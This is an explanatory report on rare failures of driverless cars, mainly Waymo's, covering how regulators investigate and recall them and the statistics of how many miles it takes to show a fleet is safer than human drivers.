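# Rare events in autonomous driving: how they are tested, investigated and reported

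## What counts as a rare event, and who examines it

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its main rivals are Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Everyday driving gives engineers and regulators many examples of common situations but few of rare ones, so rare situations are harder to design for and to judge.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta towards a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away down the far side.

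The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The file lists no crashes, no injuries and one incident under "other", which was a media report.

### The terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions and needs no human to take over. Driver assistance that depends on a person paying attention is not an ADS, even if it does all the steering.

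The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which it has approval to drive. Companies widen it as they grow. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the state's utilities commission. An ODD limits roads and weather but leaves open most of what a vehicle may encounter within those limits. For example, a school bus can stop on almost any street.

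A scenario describes the road layout, participants, movements and conditions of a traffic situation. The more detailed the description, the rarer the scenario looks. "A stopped school bus" occurs daily in term time. "A stopped school bus on a cross street, approached from its right-hand side, with children stepping off on that same side" is much less common, and with a few more details it has probably happened only once. Any claim that a failure was a one-in-a-million event therefore depends on a choice about which events to count as the same.

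The long tail is the many kinds of scenario that are each rare but together account for a substantial share of the risk. If there were a hundred such kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, a car would encounter one of them every 100,000 miles on average, well within the working life of a taxi. Fixing one kind would remove 1% of these encounters.

Exposure is the number of miles or encounters in which a given failure could have occurred, and the choice between them can greatly change how rare the failure appears. Suppose a fleet's cars approach a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and illegally pass it one time in 500. These invented figures give one failure per 10 million miles, which sounds negligible, but one per 500 encounters with a stopped bus, which is the rate that matters to a parent at the bus stop.

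A recall is a formal filing with NHTSA that names a safety defect and its remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update, so the cars don't have to go to a workshop. Waymo's filing about flooded roads, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is typical. It covers 3,791 systems and lists the share with the defect as 100%, because they all run the same faulty software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD of the whole fleet through weather controls and map changes. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the filing reached NHTSA on 6 May.

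Narrowing the ODD was an interim remedy, meant to keep cars away from the hazard until the defect could be corrected permanently. That permanent correction, called the final remedy, did not yet exist. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

### Three meanings of "rare"

People who talk about rare events in driving tend to run together three different things.

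An event can be rare per mile, meaning that a car seldom encounters it on the roads where it drives. This rate depends on the roads and traffic, whether or not anyone has collected data on it, and can eventually be measured with enough driving.

An event can also be rare in a company's training and test data. Events that are rare on the road are often rare in the data too, but not always. Engineers can stage or simulate a situation that hardly ever happens until they have thousands of examples. Conversely, a company that expands into new territory may have few records of something local drivers see every week. Freeway roadworks are ordinary for a commuter, but a fleet that has spent years on city streets will have much less driverless experience of them. Waymo, for example, began its freeway service only in 2025.

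The designers never imagined some events, so they wrote no requirements and built no tests for them. Nobody can estimate in advance how often these events will happen, because nobody has described what to count.

Real failures are hard to classify, and outsiders misjudge them. On the flooded road, the car detected the water and slowed down, so somebody had thought about floods and given the software a response, even though the failure looks like an oversight by the designers. That response was wrong for a fast road. Waymo described its restrictions of 20 April as "additional", which also suggests that it had already considered floods.

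Freeway construction zones are a more mixed case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars may have entered the zones at speed because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. More examples of cones and barriers in the training data might well fix the first problem, but they would do little for a car that recognises the closure and enters it anyway to avoid another hazard.

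*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the best candidate for an unimagined event in Waymo's recent record. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo must have designed the car to follow hand signals, but only its engineers know whether anyone had considered what the car should do when it can't see them.

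Each kind of rare event needs a different remedy. More driving helps with events that are rare only per mile. Deliberate data collection or simulation helps where data are scarce. For events nobody has imagined, a company can search for hazards on paper before launch and monitor its fleet closely afterwards, but monitoring detects such an event only once it has happened on a public road.

### How a fleet makes rare events regular

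The arithmetic is short:

expected events per week = miles driven per week × events per mile

In its October 2025 file, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would happen about once every five weeks. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would go more than 800 years, on average, between such events.

Five weeks is an average, and the gaps between events vary by chance. If the events occur independently, the probability of at least one in any given five weeks is about 63%, and about one ten-week stretch in seven has none. A couple of months without an event is therefore weak evidence that a problem has gone away.

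NHTSA applied the same reasoning in reverse. It knew of one illegal pass of a school bus by a fleet that had driven more than 100 million miles, and concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". The inference is sound as far as it goes, because a bystander with a camera is unlikely to have caught the only incident. Further cases came to light. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, also from Reuters, reports 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six more recorded by Atlanta's public schools.

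The fleet has grown much larger since that file. Waymo reports on its safety data page that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would have happened about 27 times over that distance, but on average less than once in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers would know such an event well, even though it might never have happened in Atlanta.

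The newest figure for the size of Waymo's driverless fleet is 4,488 cars, all of which Waymo recalled in November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The cars ran in 15 cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026).

The number of trips is less certain. In March 2026, Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week, InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. A spokesperson still said "over half a million" in November. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that state data for September show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone, about 357,000 a week. Hubbard also found that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Rides are therefore a poor measure of exposure, because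 an empty car can also drive past a school bus.

The calculation depends most on weekly mileage, and the latest figure is second-hand. The forecasting site FutureSearch puts it at 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 6 million by 24 November. At 6 million miles a week, the event that happened every five weeks now happens every twelve days, with no change in how each car drives. Waymo would have had to cut its failure rate by two thirds since October 2025 to keep the number of incidents level. The number of crashes can therefore rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, while the company has reported fewer per million miles in each year since 2023.

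Tesla's exposure is much smaller and harder to interpret. The company claimed 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis in December 2026, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor. Supervised miles are not ADS miles in the sense used here, because a person was there to catch rare failures.

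### Who examines them in the United States

No federal agency approves an ADS before it goes on the road. NHTSA's powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and its first source of information is the crash reports required by its Standing General Order. According to Waymo, operators must report physical contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. That threshold is far lower than the one for police records of human crashes. NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) notes in its data release notes, so anyone comparing minor crashes from before and after the change should check that the definitions match.

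The order covers only crashes, which leaves a large gap. The Atlanta car hit nothing, and Waymo reported no collisions in the closed freeway lanes. The company's headline comparison, 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, draws on the same crash reports, so it is unaffected when a car illegally passes a school bus without crashing. NHTSA learns of near misses and traffic violations from the press, a school district, the police, or the company itself.

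When a pattern looks like a defect, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can open a preliminary evaluation, as it did after the Atlanta incident, and demand records from the manufacturer. It can then carry out a deeper engineering analysis and, if it establishes a safety defect, order a recall. Companies usually file a recall themselves before they are ordered to. NHTSA can also reopen the matter with a recall query, which examines whether the remedy worked. On 9 November 2026 it opened one into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and their behaviour around school buses.

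The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from NHTSA, investigates individual crashes, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot order a recall, fine a company or take a car off the road. Its current Waymo work includes *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on an unoccupied car that struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a Santa Monica school zone at about 8:30 on a January morning. NHTSA is conducting its own investigation of the collision and has to ask whether the vehicle has a defect. The NTSB may also look at the street, the school's drop-off arrangements and the way the company runs its fleet.

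States grant permission to operate. In California, the DMV issues testing and deployment permits and approves the ODD, while the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Under rules from April 2026, the DMV can prohibit one part of an operation while leaving the rest of the permit in force. One such restriction is the freeway ban it placed on Waymo on 11 November 2026, which lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

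At the federal level, NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can force a recall, but the DMV can stop the driving first and leave the company to make the case for restarting. This is a considerable advantage when a failure is rare, because it may be months before anyone has enough incidents to prove a defect.

The DMV has no authority outside its own state, though, and other states require less. Most of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, which Kothari notes have fewer restrictions. Cities have even less say. Some San Diego officials objected to Waymo's arrival in 2026 and asked the state for more control over when and where the cars may run.

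### Other countries

Elsewhere, regulators do more before a car reaches the road. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles, holds a named company responsible for how each one drives, licenses operators of driverless services and appoints inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Ministers announced in June 2025 that commercial pilots would start in spring 2026, ahead of the Act's full introduction in the second half of 2027. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. The EU rules for approval have covered fully automated vehicles since 2022, and member states decide where such cars may drive. Many of the technical requirements come from a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which writes rules but does not conduct investigations. In China, the industry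 ministry admits vehicle models to the market, the market regulator handles recalls, the traffic police deal with crashes, and city governments license the robotaxi services on their own streets.

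## How many miles it takes to measure a rare failure

The simplest way to find out how often a driverless car fails is to drive it a long way and count its failures. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that measuring the rate of deaths this way would take at least hundreds of millions of miles. They concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before launch.

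### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has a fixed chance F of failing in any one mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing a mile without failure is 1 − F, its chance of completing two is (1 − F)², and its chance of completing n is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn).

Now suppose the test cars drive n miles and nothing goes wrong. The cars may be good, or they may be bad and lucky. To make luck an unlikely explanation, the tester picks n so large that a car with failure rate F would have had only a small chance of such a clean run. For 95% confidence that chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.95. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives the bound:

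miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

To show with 95% confidence that a car's failures are at least a given distance apart on average, the car has to drive about three times that distance without a failure.

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996 divided by 0.0000000109), which is Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure. The distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

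The 95% is the chance that the test would fail a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver, so such a car would still pass one time in 20. A car ten times safer than a human driver could also fail, because it would have about a one in four chance of a death within 275 million miles.

### Measuring the rate, and beating the human one

A clean run puts a ceiling on the failure rate without measuring it. Measurement needs failures to count, and the count itself varies by chance. If failures occur independently, a count of x typically varies by about √x, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side. As a share of the count, the error is 1.96/√x. For an error of 20%:

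failures needed = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96

At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would occur in about 8.8 billion miles. Reducing the error from 20% to 10% would require data on four times as many deaths, and therefore four times as many miles.

The number of miles needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers depends on how much safer it is. The formula in Kalra and Paddock divides by the square of the gap between the two death rates, so small improvements take far more miles to prove. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it at 95% confidence. With 5 billion miles, it would have an even chance. If the improvement were only 5%, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

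Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If the cars are 80% safer, an exact version of the test, which allows for up to two deaths, needs about 580 million miles. A big fleet can drive that far in a few years.

### Bigger fleets

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million failure-free miles and 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Waymo already has well over 100 cars. At the latest estimate of 6 million miles a week, its fleet would cover 275 million miles in 46 weeks and 8.8 billion in 28 years.

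Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied to Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the original calculation was about whether to allow mass operation at all. Strigini compared this decision with aircraft certification. Regulators can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. A large fleet makes the measurement possible, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

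### Using milder crashes as evidence

An undated post on the website Driverless Future objects to the focus on deaths. It argues that crashes of different severity are correlated, so a car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. It adds that ordinary crashes are common enough to measure early, and the mileages in Kalra and Paddock support this.

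| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

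Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 exceed every figure in the injury and crash columns.

The correlation is harder to rely on. To estimate a death rate from an injury rate, researchers need to know how many injury crashes there are for each fatal one, and that ratio differs between human drivers and an ADS. In Waymo's published figures for its five established service areas, human drivers have one serious or fatal crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo has one for about every 60. The difference favours Waymo, but it means that researchers can't apply the human ratio to an ADS.

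The mix of crash types also differs between ADS and human-driven vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal ADS reports with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes among ADS crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions, and for crashes in which one car turns across another's path it was 0.23 to 0.46 times. In junction crashes between vehicles on crossing straight paths, the ADS car was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles in the same position.

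Driverless Future concedes that the correlation will be different for driverless cars, but says it is hard to imagine one with few injury crashes and many deaths. That is reasonable as a general expectation, but it may not hold for a fault that appears only in a rare and fast situation, such as a closed freeway lane. Such a fault could kill people while adding almost nothing to the count of ordinary crashes.

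### What the assessor already believed

Before a car goes on the road, engineers review its design, test its parts and run it in simulation. The zero-failure bound does not use this evidence. Bayesian statistics includes it by starting from a stated degree of belief (the prior) and updating that belief as the car accumulates miles.

The prior has to cover every possible failure rate, but few people can say how likely they think each one is. Choosing a convenient mathematical curve instead adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the data contain almost no failures.

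*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states how confident they are that the car already meets an engineering goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers. They also state the lowest failure rate any car could have, which is above zero because tyres burst and engines fail. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the car among all those that fit these two statements.

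For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior is simple. It treats the car as either exactly at the goal or only just as bad as the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, here the human one. Each death-free mile then shifts the odds a little towards the good car:

odds after = odds before × e^((human rate − goal rate) × miles)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles to multiply them by the required 2.1. One who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles to multiply them by 171. For even starting odds, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the zero-failure bound.

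Good enough prior evidence can therefore reduce the driving needed by three quarters. But an assessor who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver has assumed most of the conclusion before the test driving begins. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could rest on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. That is plausible where stopping is the right response, but less convincing where the safe response depends on understanding the scene, as it did for the Waymo car on the flooded road.

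A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. With the same 90% prior, Zhao and colleagues find that it would take 3.88 billion miles with one death to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. For the more modest claim of matching human drivers, their formula gives about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 69 million with no deaths. The increase is so large because the method has to allow for the possibility that the good car is nearly perfect. Such a car would be so unlikely to kill anyone that a death most likely means the car is not nearly perfect.

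Strigini, a co-author of the paper, concludes from this work that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence one could justify beforehand.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but fleets get new software and move into new cities. Driverless Future presents software updates as a reason for optimism, since a company can correct a fault in every car at once and the failure rate should fall with each correction. That may usually happen, but an update can also introduce a fault into every car.

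In an example from Zhao and colleagues, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the assessor with the 90% prior, and the company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The figures are the same for a move from city A to city B.

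The 170 million miles is more than A needed from scratch, because the assessor had direct evidence about A's design but has said only that B is probably no worse. A's spotless record doesn't rule out the least favourable case, in which A is excellent and B is only as good as a human driver. A company could avoid the extra miles by assessing B's design afresh, which takes effort but doesn't require more driving.

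The trend across software versions is not a substitute for these test miles. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. The group's later paper recommends using such models to plan tests but argues against basing safety decisions on them.

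Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers, arguing that splitting them would leave too few in each group. It notes that researchers pooled different makers' systems when they evaluated automatic emergency braking. Recent releases account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so fast, but the pooled rate is still an average over software that Waymo has mostly replaced. The company uses separate tests before launch to decide whether each new release is ready.

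### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Two notable comparisons, one by the company and one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, leave out freeways.

Waymo counts all the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles, whoever was at fault. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars drive. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

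*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles. Because the federal reporting threshold is so low, the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have called the police about, which left 64 Waymo crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
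|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Police-reportable crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Nonfatal injury crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate because they are based on crash counts calculated from its percentages: 183 with an injury, 80 with an airbag deployment and 3 with a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death.

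There is strong evidence that Waymo has far fewer injury and airbag crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities. Even the lower ends of the intervals are large reductions. Without the correction for unreported injuries, there would still be a reduction of about 74%. The serious-injury result is convincing for the fleet as a whole, but it is based on three crashes, and Waymo marks a crash's serious-injury outcome as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

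Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is stronger for Los Angeles. With no such crash in 67.1 million miles there, the bound from the start of this section puts the rate below 0.045 per million miles at 95% confidence, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have had no serious crashes in Atlanta about 15% of the time.

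#### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, but includes any in its other outcomes.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in their 50 million miles. Their human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so Waymo could have expected 1.1. A fleet that merely matched human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. (The rate is about twice the one in *Driving to safety* because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash rather than every person killed, and because it applies only to city streets.)

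At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. A total of zero or one would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but a total of three would be inconclusive. The mileage is therefore almost enough to be informative about deaths on surface streets, and a published count would help.

#### What independent analysts dispute

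The choice of human benchmark makes the biggest difference in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS study puts it at 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the two sources agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's rate for San Francisco is still more than three times the IIHS rate. This is probably largely because the IIHS study covers the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90% if it were measured against the IIHS rate with the same correction added. Waymo's weighting is sensible, since city-centre streets have more crashes, but outsiders should know how much the San Francisco result depends on it.

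Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons because they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Using reports from all ADS companies, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. The share rose to 44% among driverless cars with passengers, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars crash less often, but empty cars still explain part of the lower injury figures.

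Some critics also consider the average human driver a low standard. Driverless Future asks why a machine that never drinks or gets tired should be measured against people who do. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage figures needed to calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers. Another concern is that old cars make the human record look worse. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles and found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those against all vehicles.

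The crash descriptions come from the companies, which could bias any analysis that uses them. Jang had a language model classify the descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. The coded point of contact showed that the ADS car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of these that way from the company's description. Jang therefore relied on the coded fields for rear-end crashes, and they still showed ADS cars striking other vehicles only about an eighth as often as other vehicles struck them. That supports the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do.

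The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from an earlier period. It judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

These results don't carry over to other companies. Teoh and colleagues calculated rates only for Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage, and they warn that the results may not hold in cities that Waymo enters later. The results may also not hold on freeways, where Waymo says it has still driven too few miles for a comparison.

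### How a good average hides a bad scenario

An average over all miles gives most weight to the situations that occur most often. In an invented example, a fleet and a group of human drivers each cover 100 million miles and encounter someone directing traffic by hand once every 10,000 miles.

| Invented example | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 398 | 78 |
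| Traffic directed by hand | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 88 |

The fleet has 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but five times as many when someone directs traffic by hand. Fixing that fault completely would barely change the overall figure. But if the company expanded into an area where hand-directed traffic was ten times as common, the human total would rise to 418 injury crashes and the fleet's to 178, shrinking the fleet's advantage from 78% to 57% with no change in the software.

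Waymo's real figures also vary by type of crash. It had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had overall, with 96% fewer at intersections and 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, but the difference isn't statistically significant. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record includes 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers, so its rate of these crashes is very unlikely to be above the human rate, at least on Waymo's benchmark.

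Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose study Jang summarises, matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of crashing were about five times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk, and about twice as high when turning. The sample mixes driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so it can't show that Waymo has either weakness, but a single overall crash rate couldn't rule them out.

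When a scenario is tested separately, the zero-failure bound applies to encounters instead of miles. In the invented example, human drivers have an injury crash once in 5,000 encounters with hand-directed traffic. To show at 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, a fleet needs about 15,000 encounters without an injury crash, which takes 150 million miles of driving. At 6 million miles a week, that is about six months, during which the software that handles the scenario would have to stay the same. The same arithmetic applies to a software fix, but it cannot be used for a scenario that nobody has thought to count.

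## Finding rare scenarios and deciding which to test

A company has to write down a scenario before it can count its encounters with it, and the list of possible scenarios grows very quickly as the descriptions become more detailed. Engineers might describe an intersection by ten factors, such as the weather, the light, the width of the road and what the nearest pedestrian is doing. With five possible values for each factor, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million.

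A company could simulate that many combinations. At 20 seconds each in real time, they would take one computer about six years, or a thousand computers just over two days. But twenty factors give 95 trillion combinations, which would take a thousand computers 60,000 years. Real traffic has many more than twenty factors. Some, such as a cyclist's speed, vary continuously, so using only five values for each is a simplification.

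Engineers therefore test a selection. In pairwise testing, every pair of values from two different factors appears together in at least one test. Ten factors with five values each have 1,125 such pairs, and because each test includes 45 of them, a few dozen tests are enough. This works well for finding faults that need two conditions at once, but it can miss faults that need three or four. It also covers only the factors the engineers listed.

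### The crash of 8 May 2026

The collision behind Waymo's recall 26E087 required several conditions at once. *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, TecnoAndroid's Italian summary of the filing, describes how a police officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop. The car stopped at the line, and cross traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

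The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command while the officer was out of view. Waymo has linked only one collision to the fault. The company began sending out a software update in mid-September and filed a recall on 19 November, after the update had reached the whole fleet. TecnoAndroid attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle hand signals.

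Every element of this crash is ordinary. Invented figures show how the combination becomes rare:

| Condition | How often it holds, given the ones above | Miles between occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Police direct traffic by hand | Once in 10,000 miles | 10,000 |
| An officer signals the car to stop | 1 in 2 | 20,000 |
| Traffic then hides the officer | 1 in 10 | 200,000 |
| The way ahead looks clear before the officer reappears | 1 in 20 | 4 million |
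| Another vehicle is approaching out of sight | 1 in 50 | 200 million |

At this rate, Waymo could expect one or two such crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles. But a car with this fault would move against the officer's signal once every 4 million miles, 50 times as often as it crashed. In a fleet driving 6 million miles a week, the mistake would occur about three times every two weeks. The company could find the fault well before the first crash if it looked for this mistake rather than only for crashes.

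The table lists each condition's frequency given the ones above it because the conditions tend to occur together. Police tend to direct traffic where it is heavy, which is also where large vehicles block the view. Multiplying the conditions' separate frequencies across all driving would make the combination look rarer than it is.

The order of events matters too. A pairwise test plan might well include a police officer and a blocked view. But if the view is blocked from the start, the car never detects the officer's command, so the test won't reveal the fault that makes it lose a command when the view is blocked afterward.

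### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that the benefit of fixing rare failures one by one depends on how many kinds there are. For example, two fleets could each have one failure per million miles, with 10 equally common types of failure in one fleet and 100,000 in the other.

| | 10 types | 100,000 types |
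|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once in | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| At 6 million miles a week, each type occurs once in | 12 days | 320 years |
| Share of the risk removed by fixing ten types | 100% | 0.01% |

Both fleets would have about six failures a week, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from the failure rates alone. In the fleet with 100,000 types, engineers who fixed every failure they saw for a year would make about 310 corrections and reduce the risk by 0.3%.

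A real fleet probably has some common types of failure and many rare ones. If ten common types caused half the failures and 100,000 rare types caused the rest, fixing the ten common types would halve the failure rate, but fixing ten more would hardly change it. Early improvement would therefore be a poor guide to later improvement.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that every type needs its own fix. If Waymo's update makes the car retain an officer's last command whenever the officer is out of view, the update should work whether a bus, a lorry or a crowd is in the way. Engineers could describe thousands of scenes in which the car fails for this one reason. A single type of failure can also have more than one cause. Waymo's July filing to NHTSA, for example, gave two possible causes for its cars entering freeway work zones. The number of fixes a fleet needs therefore depends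 on the number of causes, which a list of scenes doesn't show.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

A company can get some evidence of how many types of failure it has yet to find in its fleet by checking how often failures repeat. There are probably not many left if the same few types keep recurring, and a great many if almost every failure is new.

The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

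chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / total events

Suppose a company has logged 200 failures and sorted them into 65 types:

| Times each type has occurred | Number of types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 65 | 200 |

Of the 200 failures in the log, 30 are of a type that occurred only once. Each of those 30 would have been a new type to someone who had seen only the other 199 failures, so about 15% of future failures (30/200) should also be of a new type.

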